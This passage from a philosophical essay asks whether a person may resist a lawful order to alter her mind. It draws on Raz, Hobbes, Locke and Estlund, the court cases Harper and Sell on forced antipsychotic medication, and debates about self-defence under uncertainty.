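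Raz answers that authority covers only matters on which it is better to comply with reason than to decide for oneself (*The Problem of Authority*, 2006). Most of us should choose our own friends even if a committee would choose better, and religious convictions seem an even clearer example. But the board is deciding how to treat five patients, not what Ines should believe, and getting the treatment right matters a great deal. Its order affects both the patients' treatment and her religion, and Raz's condition doesn't settle which description to use. It would be odd, though, if the condition protected Ines from a board that wanted to improve her beliefs but not from one that erased them without caring what they were.

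Critics also deny that good judgement is enough for authority. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial expert whose instructions would improve your savings but who has no right to give you orders. A retired epidemiologist might judge the case better than the board does, but Ines would have no duty to obey her. If they are right, the board's authority must come partly from something besides its reliability, such as the democratic origin of the law.

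Raz accepts that authority varies from person to person. A pharmacologist, for example, may not be bound by the government's view of which drugs are safe. Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Ines is assumed to know the board's record, but a target who didn't would have the further problem of judging whether the board is legitimate.

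### The condemned man's liberty to resist

Thomas Hobbes defends nearly unlimited government, but part of his view supports Ines. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argues that subjects authorise everything their sovereign does, so the sovereign cannot wrong them. On this view, King David injured God but not Uriah when he had the innocent Uriah killed. Yet in the chapter *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that a man may disobey if the sovereign commands him to kill or maim himself, or not to resist people who assault him, even if he has been "justly condemned".

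In chapter 14 of Leviathan, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Hobbes argues that a promise not to resist force is void, because people by nature will risk death by resisting rather than accept certain death by not resisting. He thinks everyone knows this. As evidence, he notes that armed men lead criminals to execution even though the criminals have consented to the law that condemns them.

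According to Chapter 28, the sovereign nevertheless has a right to punish, though his subjects never gave it to him. He kept the unlimited liberty that everyone has in the state of nature, while they laid down most of theirs. So his right to punish is only a liberty, and the condemned man has no duty to submit. The condemned man has no claim against the sovereign but keeps a liberty to resist, which is the reverse of the position Ines started from.

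The liberty has limits. Nobody may resist the state to defend another person, guilty or innocent, because the sovereign could then protect no one. Ines's brother therefore may not shut the vent for her. Rebels who face death may defend one another, but they lose this excuse once the sovereign offers them a pardon. By analogy, Ines could not go on fighting once the board had offered her a mask. Hobbes also says subjects may not refuse dangerous service if their refusal would frustrate the purpose of government, which is peace and common defence. A refusal that endangered five patients would hardly do that, though one during an epidemic that threatened the whole country might.

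It is unclear whether the liberty covers the mind. Hobbes mentions killing, wounding and maiming, and orders to go without food, air or medicine, but not belief. In chapter 14 he says people give up rights to secure their lives and "the means of so preserving life, as not to be weary of it". Ines will survive and may not be weary of her life afterwards, so the liberty may not extend to her case.

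But Hobbes had a reason to leave belief off his list. He thought only God could know what people believe, and that faith was therefore beyond any ruler's command. This made it easier for him to let rulers control outward worship. He cites Naaman, a biblical convert who bowed in an idol's temple while keeping his faith in his heart. The aerosol would take away the inward faith that Naaman kept. Hobbes also says, in chapter 43, that it would be madness to obey a command if doing so meant eternal damnation. If Ines believes that about losing her faith, she has at least as much reason to struggle as the man on his way to execution, though someone who would lose only a taste for opera does not.

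So Hobbes's reasoning probably extends to Ines's central convictions, though he never says so. But the fact that nobody can be expected to submit might show only that we should excuse people who resist, rather than that they are permitted to. Hobbes also lets a guilty murderer kill his guards if he can. Most modern writers on self-defence would deny that the murderer may do this, because he is liable to be punished. A better case for Ines would explain why she may resist and the murderer may not.

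### Can a government have authority over belief?

One possible explanation is that the state has power over a murderer's freedom but not over Ines's convictions. John Locke defended a limit of this kind in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), opposing a long tradition of Christian persecution. Goldie explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that the persecutors relied on Augustine's reading of "compel them to come in" in Luke's gospel and held that rulers had a duty to suppress error.

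Locke argues that people can't hand over the care of their salvation to a ruler, because nobody can believe something just because another person orders it. Rulers have only outward force, and confiscation, prison and torture can't produce the inward persuasion that faith requires. In a passage reprinted in *Understanding Can Not Be Compelled*, he also argues that a commonwealth exists only to protect *civil interests*, such as life, liberty, health and possessions.

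The Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast replied in 1690 that force can work indirectly. A fine can't make a man believe anything, but it may get him to read arguments he has been ignoring, and he may find them convincing. Proast wanted to allow force only to rulers with good grounds for their religion. Locke answered in further letters, parts of which appear in *Locke on Toleration* (2010), that rulers can't know for certain which religion is true, so each can only follow his own belief. Proast's condition therefore excludes no one, Locke argued, because every ruler will judge his own grounds.

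Jeremy Waldron thinks Proast exposed a serious weakness in Locke's argument about force. In *Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), he agrees that people can't change a belief by deciding to, but points out that a government can influence how beliefs form, for example by controlling which books people read. He also objects that the argument concerns the persecutor's rationality. If it succeeds, persecutors waste their effort, but it doesn't follow that they wrong anybody.

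The aerosol widens the gap because it changes convictions directly, without books or arguments. Locke's claim that force can't produce belief is false in Ines's case. She could object that a chemically produced conviction isn't real faith, but that objection doesn't apply to a board that isn't trying to save her soul.

Locke's point about handing over the care of one's faith holds only in a weaker form. With the aerosol available, people *could* let someone else choose their religion, so Locke would have to say that they ought not to, or that we should never presume they have agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that consent can't empower a government to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects. Replacing their consciences would fit on that list, although he didn't include it.

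The aerosol makes the worry about mistaken rulers more pressing. If a fine fails to convert a dissenter, she can still say that the ruler is wrong. A ruler with the aerosol could convert everyone who disagreed with him, and so lose his best chance of discovering a mistake.

The argument from civil interests does not depend on force being ineffective, so it still holds. It rules out a release meant to convert Ines, but the board's purpose is to treat an infection, and Locke counts health as a civil interest. Elsewhere in the *Letter*, he says that after a cattle plague a ruler may forbid the slaughter of calves, even if some people sacrifice calves to God, because the law concerns the supply of cattle, not worship. By this reasoning, the board may issue its order.

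The comparison is imperfect, because the worshippers keep their faith during the ban and can resume their sacrifices when it ends, whereas Ines will not want to resume anything afterwards. Locke's distinction between civil and religious purposes therefore does not protect her from the gravest side effects. Waldron's criticism suggests that she would do better to rely on her own right over her mind than on a limit to the purposes of government.

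### Fair procedures that reach the wrong result

The board could also be wrong. Suppose the laboratory where Ines works has mixed up two samples, and the five patients have a mild infection that will clear up without treatment. Ines has seen the records. The board considers her evidence honestly, finds it unconvincing and confirms its orders. Nothing about the patients justifies the release. If Ines has to leave the vent open, it can only be because a fair procedure produced the order.

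Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), argues that such an order can bind the person who must carry it out. He starts with Jason, a jailer who knows that a fair trial has convicted an innocent man. Jason could let the man escape his 20-year sentence without anyone noticing. Estlund thinks Jason may jail him and even has a duty to. For readers who disagree, he offers a version in which the prisoner did embezzle $1,000 but deserved at most five years. It seems wrong for Jason to decide privately to release him after five years, even though holding him any longer means imprisoning someone who should be free.

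According to Estlund, an order binds only if somebody has made a fair and competent effort to find the truth, a requirement he calls the *honest mistake standard*. If the citizens had voted to jail whomever they disliked, the procedure would have been fair in the sense that each had one vote, but Jason would have no duty to enforce the result. Authority also has a *range of error*, so an order doesn't bind if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the authority sees them, or if the authority's view of the facts is not even close to a reasonable one. For example, no trial could oblige Jason to boil a prisoner in oil.

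The order to the doctor seems to pass. It would be just if the board were right about the infection and five lives were enough to justify the release, and confusing two samples is an ordinary mistake. On Estlund's view, the doctor should therefore release the aerosol even if he privately believes Ines. McMahan disagrees about the gravest cases. He thinks institutions can't make it permissible for an executioner to kill someone he knows is innocent, and he might say the same about replacing an innocent woman's firmly held beliefs.

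Estlund doesn't discuss what the prisoner may do. He does say that an authority of the right kind is entitled to have its will done, which suggests that the prisoner may not escape either. But Jason took the job voluntarily, and he gives up nothing comparable to 20 years of his life by keeping the cell locked. If he left the door open by accident, few people would blame an innocent man for walking out. Ines is in the prisoner's position, and she has not even been accused of anything.

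Later work on soldiers supports this distinction. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund stresses that an order can wrong its victim without the obedient soldier doing wrong. Ines could then have a serious complaint against the board and none against the doctor. That makes it harder to argue that the doctor is liable to a broken arm, but it doesn't oblige Ines to accept the loss. Unlike enemy soldiers, who are not subject to the state that orders the attack on them, Ines is subject to the board. Its democratic authority may give her some duty to bear the harm from its honest mistakes, as we expect people to pay a tax that was badly calculated, though losing one's central convictions is a much greater harm.

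Estlund also accepts that authority lapses if obedience would do enough damage, so a soldier need not obey an order that would help cause civilisation to collapse. He denies that killing innocent people is obviously enough damage, at least in war. Massimo Renzo, in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018), holds that a good-faith order from a legitimate state creates a duty that other reasons can override. As Estlund reads Renzo, a soldier may disobey if he has made proper enquiries and is justifiably confident that the order is unjust. Ines has seen the laboratory records, so she might meet these conditions.

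Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023) argue in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* that these limits are too vague, because neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately separates seriously wrong orders that bind from those that don't. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) goes further and denies that democratic officials have any special immunity from defensive force when they commit severe injustices. On that view, if Ines could permissibly break the arm of a private doctor who released the aerosol for no good reason, the board's order would not protect the doctor in this case.

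The order seems to make some difference, because a system of courts and boards could not work if everyone with private evidence ignored their orders. But the order creates a weaker duty for the target than for the official. Ines may well have to put up with a mistaken quarantine, but she probably does not have to accept losing her faith because of the board's mistake.

### Appeal, open refusal, evasion and lying

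Some ways of disobeying a fair authority damage it more than others, and an appeal isn't disobedience at all. Even Hobbes lets subjects sue the sovereign under existing law, before judges whom the sovereign appoints. An appeal helps Ines only if the board waits for the result, and the same problem arises when courts order psychiatric medication. A prisoner who wins his appeal after two years still gets the rest of his life back, but if the board had already gone ahead, Ines would no longer want what she had won. If a quick appeal could have stopped the release and she didn't bother to make one, though, she can hardly claim that anything harsher was necessary.

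If she loses, she can refuse openly. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defends certain public, nonviolent breaches of the law by people who accept the legal consequences and so show that they respect the system as a whole. Locke similarly advises in the *Letter* that a person whose conscience forbids what a law commands should disobey it and bear the penalty.

This advice assumes that the penalty differs from the thing refused. Ines could go to prison for refusing to open a vent herself. But if officers then open it while she is at home, bearing the consequences means breathing the aerosol and losing her faith, even though she took no part in causing that loss.

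Rawls calls refusal that a person hides from the authorities *conscientious evasion*. Ines would be doing this if she secretly disconnected her vent so that it only looked open. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates declines to escape from an unjust death sentence, partly because he thinks that private people who nullify court judgements help to destroy the laws. Hobbes, by contrast, thinks that a captive in chains may escape "by any means whatsoever", because nobody who trusted him with so little liberty could claim that he had agreed to obey. Evasion gives officials no chance to answer or to find another way of treating the patients, which is a reason to prefer open refusal whenever it has some prospect of working.

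Lying to the board is worse than lying to the doctor after the board has decided. Suppose Ines falsely tells the hearing that she has a heart condition and that the aerosol would kill her. On Estlund's account, the board's orders bind partly because its procedure tends to discover the truth, and her lie would corrupt the evidence it relies on. She could not then fairly complain that the procedure had failed her. She could, however, stay silent rather than help the board make its case against her, just as Hobbes thinks nobody has to confess to a crime without an assurance of pardon. Officials who had already decided to ignore her evidence would have a weaker claim to honest testimony.

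### Ines's options under the order

Suppose again that the board is right and that the five patients will die without treatment. For the table, suppose also that the order covers the vent but doesn't mention masks, and that each theory applies to Ines. This requires that Raz's conditions are met, that Hobbes's liberty covers the mind, and that the duty Estlund describes extends to targets as well as officials.

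| Option | Raz | Hobbes | Locke | Estlund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to cooperate | Closed if the order requires her help | Open | Open if she accepts the penalty | Closed if the order requires her help |
| Wear a mask | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Shut the vent | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Lie to the doctor | Closed | Probably open | Closed | Closed |
| Injure the doctor | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |

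Several of these verdicts depend on the assumptions. If deciding for oneself about one's convictions matters more than deciding correctly, Raz's conditions are not met, and Ines may do whatever she would have been permitted to do without the order. The same is true on Estlund's view if only officials have a duty to carry out orders. If Hobbes's liberty protects only life and limb, she must leave the vent open, but she may still wear the mask, because he lets subjects do as they like where the law sets no rule.

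The board might also forbid masks. Since a mask takes nothing from the patients, the order's only purpose would be to make sure that Ines's convictions changed. On Raz's theory, the order would not help her follow any reason she has. Locke would place it outside the civil interests that a government exists to protect, and Estlund could say that it is not even close to just. Of the four, only Hobbes thinks that the sovereign could give the order without wronging her, and even he would probably let her keep the mask on.

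## What may patients and prisoners do when treatment of the mind is ordered by law?

The doctor's aerosol is hypothetical, but courts and prison officials do order people to take drugs that act on the mind. The best-known cases concern antipsychotics, which doctors use to treat schizophrenia and related disorders. These drugs are meant to help a patient think clearly, and their mental effects usually wear off when he stops taking them, so they seldom amount to value modification in the full sense. But they come close enough to show what options a legal system leaves someone who objects.

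### Walter Harper's refusal

The leading US decision is the Supreme Court's *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990). Walter Harper went to prison for robbery in 1976 and took antipsychotics willingly for years. After he assaulted two nurses while on parole, the state of Washington put him in a centre for convicts with serious mental disorders. In November 1982 he refused to keep taking the drugs. He complained that one of them had paralysed the right side of his body, and he told a hearing that he would rather die than take medication.

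Under the centre's policy, staff could medicate an unwilling prisoner if he had a mental disorder that left him gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm to himself, other people or property. A psychiatrist had to prescribe the drug. The prisoner then got at least 24 hours' notice of a hearing, and staff could not medicate him in the meantime. The case was heard by a psychiatrist, a psychologist and an official of the centre, none of whom was currently treating him. He could attend, present evidence and question the staff, with help from an adviser who was not a lawyer. If he lost, he could appeal to the superintendent and then ask a state court for review. Doctors also had to keep reviewing the treatment. Harper lost, and staff medicated him against his will for all but one month of the next three and a half years.

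Harper argued that only a judge could authorise giving him antipsychotics against his will, and only after finding him incompetent to decide for himself. The US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a state may give the drugs to an unwilling prisoner if he is seriously mentally ill, poses a danger to himself or others, and stands to benefit medically. The majority accepted that Harper had a significant interest in refusing, but asked only whether the policy was reasonably related to the prison's legitimate aims. This test is much easier to pass than the one for a lesser-evil justification.

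Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had undervalued what Harper stood to lose. Forced drugging that alters a person's will and mind, he wrote, takes away liberty "in the most literal and fundamental sense". He spoke of a "liberty of citizens to resist" such drugs. He seems to have meant a right to refuse them that courts should protect, not a licence to fight the staff. He also pointed out that the written policy didn't require the treatment to benefit the prisoner's health. And he thought the committee was biased, because one psychiatrist had treated Harper, recommended the drugs, joined the committee that approved them for the long term six weeks later, and then prescribed more.

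The dispute about the committee affects whether Harper had a moral duty to submit. On Estlund's account, an order creates a duty to obey only if it comes from a fair and competent effort to find the truth. The hearings probably met that standard if the majority was right about them. But if they were a "mock trial", as Stevens said, Harper had little more reason to defer to the committee than to anyone else who wanted him quiet.

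### Making a defendant fit for trial

Charles Sell was in a different position, because no court had convicted him of anything. He was a former dentist with a long history of delusions, and the US government had charged him with insurance fraud and later with attempted murder. A judge found him mentally unfit for trial, and he refused the antipsychotics that might have made him fit. In the US Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003), the majority assumed that he was not dangerous, because the government had not contested that finding. It held that a court may order medication just to make a defendant fit for trial, but only on four conditions:

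1. An important public interest is at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime. This interest is weaker if he is likely to spend a long time in an institution anyway.
2. The drugs are substantially likely to make him fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would interfere with his defence.
3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve much the same result.
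4. The drugs are medically appropriate for him.

The lower courts had not considered all of this, so the justices set the order aside. The justices' conditions are much closer to the moral tests of proportionality and necessity than the test in Harper's case is. But they still allow the state to medicate a man who may be innocent. If Sell was innocent, he had done nothing to lose his right to refuse, and the doctors would have been at most justified interferers.

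Defendants normally cannot appeal until their trial ends. The US Supreme Court let Sell appeal earlier because he would already have undergone the treatment by the end of the trial, and an acquittal could not undo it. The majority also told judges to consider ordering a defendant to take the drugs, under threat of punishment for contempt of court, before considering more intrusive methods. The defendant can then keep the drugs out of his body by accepting the penalty, which is the kind of open refusal that Locke and Rawls defended. But this protects him only until a judge decides that the threat has failed and allows an injection.

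The majority in *Sell* expected orders of this kind to be rare. Slobogin, in *Sell's Conundrums*, argues that experience has proved them wrong. The ruling still allows forced medication if the defendant is dangerous, is incompetent to make decisions about treatment, or faces a serious enough charge. He thinks these exceptions leave almost nothing of the right to refuse.

### Forced treatment under the European Convention

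Two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights apply to forced treatment. According to *The Right to Personal Integrity* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025), Article 8, on private life, protects bodily and mental integrity. Forced medication infringes this right, and even taking saliva with a swab can. But a state can justify an infringement that has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose such as preventing crime, and is proportionate to that purpose. So the right can be overridden, like the one Ines seems to have. Judges have applied Article 8 to bodies far more often than to minds, and it is unsettled whether it covers a change in someone's beliefs that causes them no distress.

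Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. Van de Pol (2023), in *Neuro-Interventions in Criminal Justice*, explains that the European Court of Human Rights decides whether medical treatment in detention falls under this ban by considering consent, medical necessity and how staff carry out the treatment. Treatment that falls under the ban is forbidden "irrespective of the conduct of the person concerned". In the language of self-defence, nobody can become liable to it, just as McMahan thinks nobody can become liable to years of torture. Van de Pol found no European case law on brain interventions meant to prevent reoffending, so it was still unclear whether replacing a prisoner's firmly held beliefs would fall under the ban.

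### When the appeals have failed

These rules let a patient object before treatment starts and ask for a review while it continues. Patients seldom win these reviews. The US Supreme Court cited studies in which independent doctors approved involuntary medication in 95% of cases in Oregon and 100% in Ohio, while internal reviewers approved it in 75% of cases in Ohio and 67% in Minnesota. A patient may keep arguing against a lawful order but may not physically resist it. Neither Harper nor Sell gained a right to fight off an injection, and the ordinary law of self-defence wouldn't normally give a patient one, since it generally covers only unlawful force.

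A patient or prisoner may still be morally permitted to resist when the law no longer permits it, because a lawful order can lack a moral justification. For example, a prisoner's illness might lead him to break televisions but never to hurt anyone. As Stevens read the Washington policy, staff could medicate him for years, at the risk of permanent involuntary movements. The majority would require that the drugs also be in his medical interest. If they weren't, saving a few televisions could hardly justify giving them to him, and the staff would be wrongfully interfering with his mind despite having a valid order.

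Even so, hitting the nurse would probably be wrong. She didn't make the decision and may have good reason to trust it. More staff would soon arrive with restraints, so he would injure her without keeping the drug out of his body. If the drug is a pill, he could hide it under his tongue and spit it out later. This would deceive the nurse, but it would protect him better than hitting her would, and it wouldn't hurt her.

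Harper did use force. One doctor linked his assault on a male nurse to his complaints about side effects, and a therapist reported that he had threatened to go on destroying property until the medication stopped. He had already smashed the inmates' stereo. Even if the assault was self-defence, breaking the stereo wasn't, because it could not block an injection. Harper used the other prisoners' loss to pressure the staff, and even Quong's agent-relative permission doesn't extend to using people.

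It is hard to say whether Harper was liable to the treatment. The records describe at least 20 serious assaults, which his doctors attributed to his illness. Thomson holds that you may kill the drugged truck driver although he isn't at fault, so on her theory a man whose illness makes him attack people may have no right against the force needed to stop him. But the driver is already bearing down on you, whereas Harper's committee acted on a prediction. And if liability requires a responsible choice, as McMahan's discussion of the careful driver suggests, Harper may have kept his right against the treatment. The staff would then have been justified interferers at best, and to be justified in resisting them, he would have needed a reason to favour himself that outweighed the danger to the people he might attack.

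### Douglas's argument from imprisonment

Some courts also order treatment to make offenders less likely to reoffend. *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’* reports that British courts can require addicted offenders to take opioid substitutes. Parts of the United States and Europe can require sex offenders to take drugs that lower their sex drive. Courts may later order brain stimulation too. Van de Pol cites an experiment in which a weak electric current through the scalp reduced aggression in a forensic population.

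Most writers on the subject had assumed that such treatment needs the offender's consent. In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Douglas (2014) asks why consent should be needed for treatment when it isn't needed for imprisonment. He imagines *minimal incarceration*, which severely limits a prisoner's movement and contact with others but leaves him as safe and healthy as the average citizen. He assumes that some criminals are liable to this for a substantial period. Many people also think that one purpose of prison is to reform criminals, so Douglas asks why they are not liable to an injection that serves the same purpose.

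Innocent people have a right to move about freely, and crime weakens that right. Anyone who accepts prison but rejects compulsory injections, on the obvious ground that an injection enters the body, therefore has to defend what Douglas calls the *Robustness Claim*, that losing one's right against an injection takes more serious offending than losing one's right against minimal incarceration. Douglas doubts that the available arguments for this claim succeed. Prison probably does more harm than a safe injection, because it damages relationships and rules out most careers. It overrides the prisoner's wishes just as much, and isolation can damage a mind too.

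Douglas also compares two cases in which a woman carries a new strain of Ebola. In one, the authorities can prevent an epidemic only by quarantining Jill for three months. In the other, they can prevent it only by injecting Jane with a drug that stops her infecting others. He thinks it isn't clear that justifying the injection would take a greater threat to the public than justifying the quarantine. He concludes only that the lack of consent may not be enough to rule out compulsory treatment of offenders, not that such treatment is justified.

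Shaw (2016), in *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, answers that emergencies are a poor guide to how a state should treat prisoners every day. She adds that showing that an epidemic outweighs each of two rights is no way to compare them, and that it is better to look at a case in which the authorities could infringe either one. Joe has an illness that makes him black out at the wheel. The authorities could either stop him from driving, which would cut him off from his friends, or forcibly inject him with a drug that keeps him conscious. Shaw thinks they should stop him from driving. Similarly, she thinks parents should ground an 11-year-old who takes dangerous risks rather than hit her, even if both would work equally well, because interfering with someone's body is more disrespectful.

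The comparison with hitting a child is weak, since a blow works by causing pain and an injection doesn't. Joe's case is more persuasive, but he has committed no crime. His case suggests that the right over one's body is weightier to begin with, but doesn't show how much of that right remains after a conviction. De Marco and Douglas (2021), in *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives*, reply that forced treatment need not express a disrespectful message, or that the appeal to disrespect adds nothing to the objection.

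Shaw admits that mental illness is a harder case for her, because many legal systems allow forced treatment of dangerous patients on the same grounds as detention, even if the patients are competent to refuse. She suggests that this practice may be too paternalistic, or that doubts about whether a patient's refusal is autonomous might justify it. Those doubts would not apply to sane offenders. Barn (2016) argues in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?* that Douglas's argument works only if imprisonment without consent is itself justifiable and doesn't differ meaningfully from forced treatment.

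### The same change by three routes

A right that concerns only the body gives odd results when the purpose of a treatment is to change the mind. Suppose a court could choose between three treatments that would make a violent man equally calm. Deep brain stimulation would severely infringe his right to bodily integrity, because surgeons would open his skull and implant electrodes. Injecting a drug would infringe it much less. Magnetic stimulation can work through a coil held near the scalp, without touching him, so it would hardly infringe the right unless its effects on his brain and behaviour count too. But all three would change his temper equally, so if he objects to that change, his objection applies as much to magnetic stimulation as to surgery.

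For this reason, Craig (quoted in Ligthart et al.) thinks the best arguments against forced brain interventions rest on "the more fundamental right" to mental integrity. Douglas called this the most promising reply to his argument, because these treatments, unlike vaccination, aim to change the mind. But he thought philosophers had studied the right too little to tell whether people keep it after committing a serious crime. Kirchmair (2019) accepts that the right is still weak in human rights law, but holds that it should come first.

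The case that an offender may still resist seems stronger for some mental changes than for others. An opioid substitute can free him from a craving he himself hates, and a drug that makes him less impulsive may help him live by values he already has. A crime could more plausibly make him liable to these treatments than to the loss of his central convictions.

### Liable to prison but not to a change of values

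If an offender is liable to a treatment, the staff who give it to him are just interferers. He has no right left to defend, so he may not fight them off, just as the jealous attacker may not fight his victim. Jane, who only caught a virus, has forfeited nothing. Pugh and Douglas (2016), in *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, compare forced treatment for controlling infectious disease with forced treatment of serious offenders, and think there is a plausible case for treating offenders too. But even if both are permissible, Jane and the offender are in different moral positions. The doctor who injects Jane is at most a justified interferer, and she keeps a right that he infringes. She still may not struggle free if many people would die because of it, but he may owe her something afterwards that nobody owes the offender.

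An offender might also be liable to confinement but not to a change of values. American law separates confinement from treatment to some extent. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), which Stevens quotes in his dissent in Harper's case, the US Supreme Court said that a conviction ends a person's right to freedom from confinement for the length of his sentence, but does not authorise the state to impose psychiatric treatment without further safeguards. The ruling requires only a fairer procedure, though, so it doesn't show that the right over one's mind is harder to lose than the right to freedom from confinement.

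Suppose a man bombs laboratories because he believes animal research is murder, and will keep doing so as long as he believes it. A drug could permanently remove this belief. If he is liable only to confinement, he may not fight his guards to escape, because holding him infringes none of his rights. But to give him the drug, the guards would need a lesser-evil justification, just as Ines's doctor does. They would have trouble finding one, because confinement already protects the laboratories. Without one, they would be acting wrongly, and he could refuse the drug, spit it out, and perhaps push them away.

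But if he could direct further bombings from his cell and only the drug would stop him, the guards might be justified, and he would have a weaker case for resisting than Ines has. She may give her convictions some extra weight against the lives of patients she did nothing to endanger, but it is hard to see why he should be allowed to put his convictions before the lives of people he is trying to kill.

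Even someone who is liable to be given the drug can reasonably ask for prison instead if it would protect people just as well. Interference must still be necessary when a person is liable to it, and for someone who would rather lose his freedom than his convictions, the drug is the greater harm. Shaw suggests that letting offenders choose may be the best policy overall, and Douglas allows for this. Prison would probably cost the public more (Shaw puts the UK cost at £40,000 a year per inmate), but saving that money is a poor reason to change someone's moral beliefs.

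## How should the target act when she cannot tell whether the interference is justified?

So far Ines has known the facts. Now suppose a man on the intercom says he is a doctor with 100 dying patients and asks her to leave her vent open while he releases the aerosol. He may be telling the truth. But a fanatic who hates her religion has been telling the same story in other buildings, with no patients to save, and Ines can't check from her flat whether this man's patients exist.

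If the man is a doctor, she probably has to leave the vent open. If he is the fanatic, she may shut it, and perhaps even kill him if nothing less will stop him. Her *fact-relative* permission, what she may do given the facts, therefore differs greatly between two situations that look the same to her. Her evidence-relative permission is the same in both because it depends on what she has good reason to believe, as it did for the two night watchmen.

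### Do people need a rule they can follow?

Helen Frowe argued in 2010 that an account of self-defence should tell people what they may do before they do it. In her example, someone comes across an actor rehearsing a gangster play. The actor points a replica gun in his direction and says "I'm going to kill you". A rule that permits shooting gunmen but not actors doesn't help someone who can't tell which he is facing. Frowe concludes that he may kill the actor if he reasonably believes that the actor will otherwise kill him and that he himself is innocent. But she doesn't think the actor is liable, since the actor threatens nobody.

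Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's “Practical Account of Self-Defence”* (2013), replies that rules about the facts guide people perfectly well. A baker can follow an instruction to take three cups of flour, even though somebody might have filled the jar with something else. People can act only on appearances, so they will do the same thing whether a rule mentions attackers or apparent attackers. He adds that Frowe's own rule requires *reasonable* beliefs, and a drugged or hypnotised person may not know that his beliefs are unreasonable. Frowe also argues that defence is too urgent for a high standard of evidence, but Steinhoff points out that a mistake can kill an innocent person, which seems to call for a higher standard.

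The recipe is a good answer if Ines has already made up her mind about the man. If she thinks he is as likely to be a doctor as a fanatic, she can't apply a rule that she may shut the vent only against fanatics. A case in van der Vossen's *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* (2016) illustrates the difficulty. Annie has three ways to stop a bomber, Vince, from killing at least 100 innocent people. One kills only Vince, another kills Vince and five of the innocents, and the third kills Vince and 95 of them. She knows which one kills five, but she can't tell the other two apart. She plainly ought to choose the one that kills five, which van der Vossen calls her *best bet*, although she knows there is a better option. Steinhoff's point about appearances doesn't cover this case, because the option she should choose doesn't appear to be the best one.

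Ines could face a similar choice. Suppose that half-closing the vent would make her lose her faith for a year instead of for good, but two of the patients, if there are any, would die. If she knew the man was a doctor, she ought to leave the vent open, and if she knew he was the fanatic, she could shut it. While she doesn't know which he is, half-closing it may be what she should do, even though it isn't the best option in either case.

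### Who is liable after an honest mistake?

Suppose Ines has strong evidence that the man is the fanatic, so she breaks his arm, but he turns out to be a doctor. Philosophers usually discuss such mistakes through a case of McMahan's. The police have warned Annie about an escaped murderer. His innocent twin, Vince, knocks on her door because his car has broken down, and she attacks him.

Frowe thinks that Annie acts permissibly but that Vince isn't liable. Van der Vossen objects that if Vince still has his right, Annie has a duty not to attack him, so other things being equal, she may not attack him. Frowe could reply that it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right, as when the doctor releases the aerosol. But the doctor can justify infringing Ines's right by appeal to the 100 lives at stake, while Annie can appeal only to her mistake.

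Quong thinks Annie is liable because she treats Vince as if he had no right against her attack. Van der Vossen thinks this is unfair to someone who followed the evidence, and says that Vince also took a risk by knocking. The comparison with Annie is strained, since Vince only asked for help. Van der Vossen thinks Annie and Vince are each liable to the other. On this view, roughly, one person may treat another as liable if she is justified in believing that he is about to violate someone's rights, or that he has culpably tried to.

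On this view, a real doctor could become liable to Ines just because her evidence suggested he was the fanatic. He could defend himself, because he would know that he wasn't about to violate anyone's rights, and a nurse who knew the truth could defend him too. A doctor would also be liable to Ines, despite his good evidence, if forged test results had convinced him that healthy people were dying and she knew about the forgery. Van der Vossen says the same about soldiers tricked into attacking peaceful neighbours.

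He admits that the view has a worrying consequence. A group of murderers who hid all the evidence by threatening the families of anyone who reported them would not be liable to defensive force. He answers that people can gain rights by doing wrong, as when a man murders a woman and inherits her money. That is a poor example because many legal systems don't let murderers inherit from their victims. In Ines's case, the view implies that a fanatic with convincing forged medical records would keep his right not to be injured.

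On Clark's view of the prankster with the fake gun, from *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights* (2025), rights depend less on other people's evidence. If the doctor imitated the fanatic on the intercom as a joke and Ines broke his arm, he would have kept his right that she not break it, but he couldn't complain or ask her to pay. A doctor who had done everything he could to prove who he was could presumably do both.

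In a 2026 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Clark also argues that Quong overlooks mistakes about whether anyone is in danger. Suppose a technician with no patients to save tests the aerosol, having good reason to think Ines's flat is empty. He doesn't know she is there, so he isn't treating her as though she had no rights. Clark thinks such mistakes can still make a person liable.

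### Strong evidence and reasonable mistakes

Having strong evidence isn't always enough to make a mistake reasonable. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, compares two mistakes. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia home at night and rushes at her in an alley, meaning only to scare her, and she uses a stun gun on him. In the second, an extraordinarily reliable source has wrongly told a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin, so she uses a stun gun on him when he comes up to shake hands. Most people think that Alishan has a complaint and that Alex doesn't, however good the dignitary's evidence was.

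Bolinger explains the difference by asking how people should share the risk of mistakes. If everyone relies on their own judgement, people who care little about hurting the innocent will strike early and be safer, while more careful people will face more danger. Members of groups that arouse suspicion will be mistakenly attacked most often. A shared norm can distribute these risks more fairly. Everyone knows that aiming a weapon or stalking someone looks threatening, and almost everyone can easily avoid doing it. A person who does it anyway has no grounds for complaint if a defender assumes the threat is real, provided that the defender has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and knows of none to the contrary.

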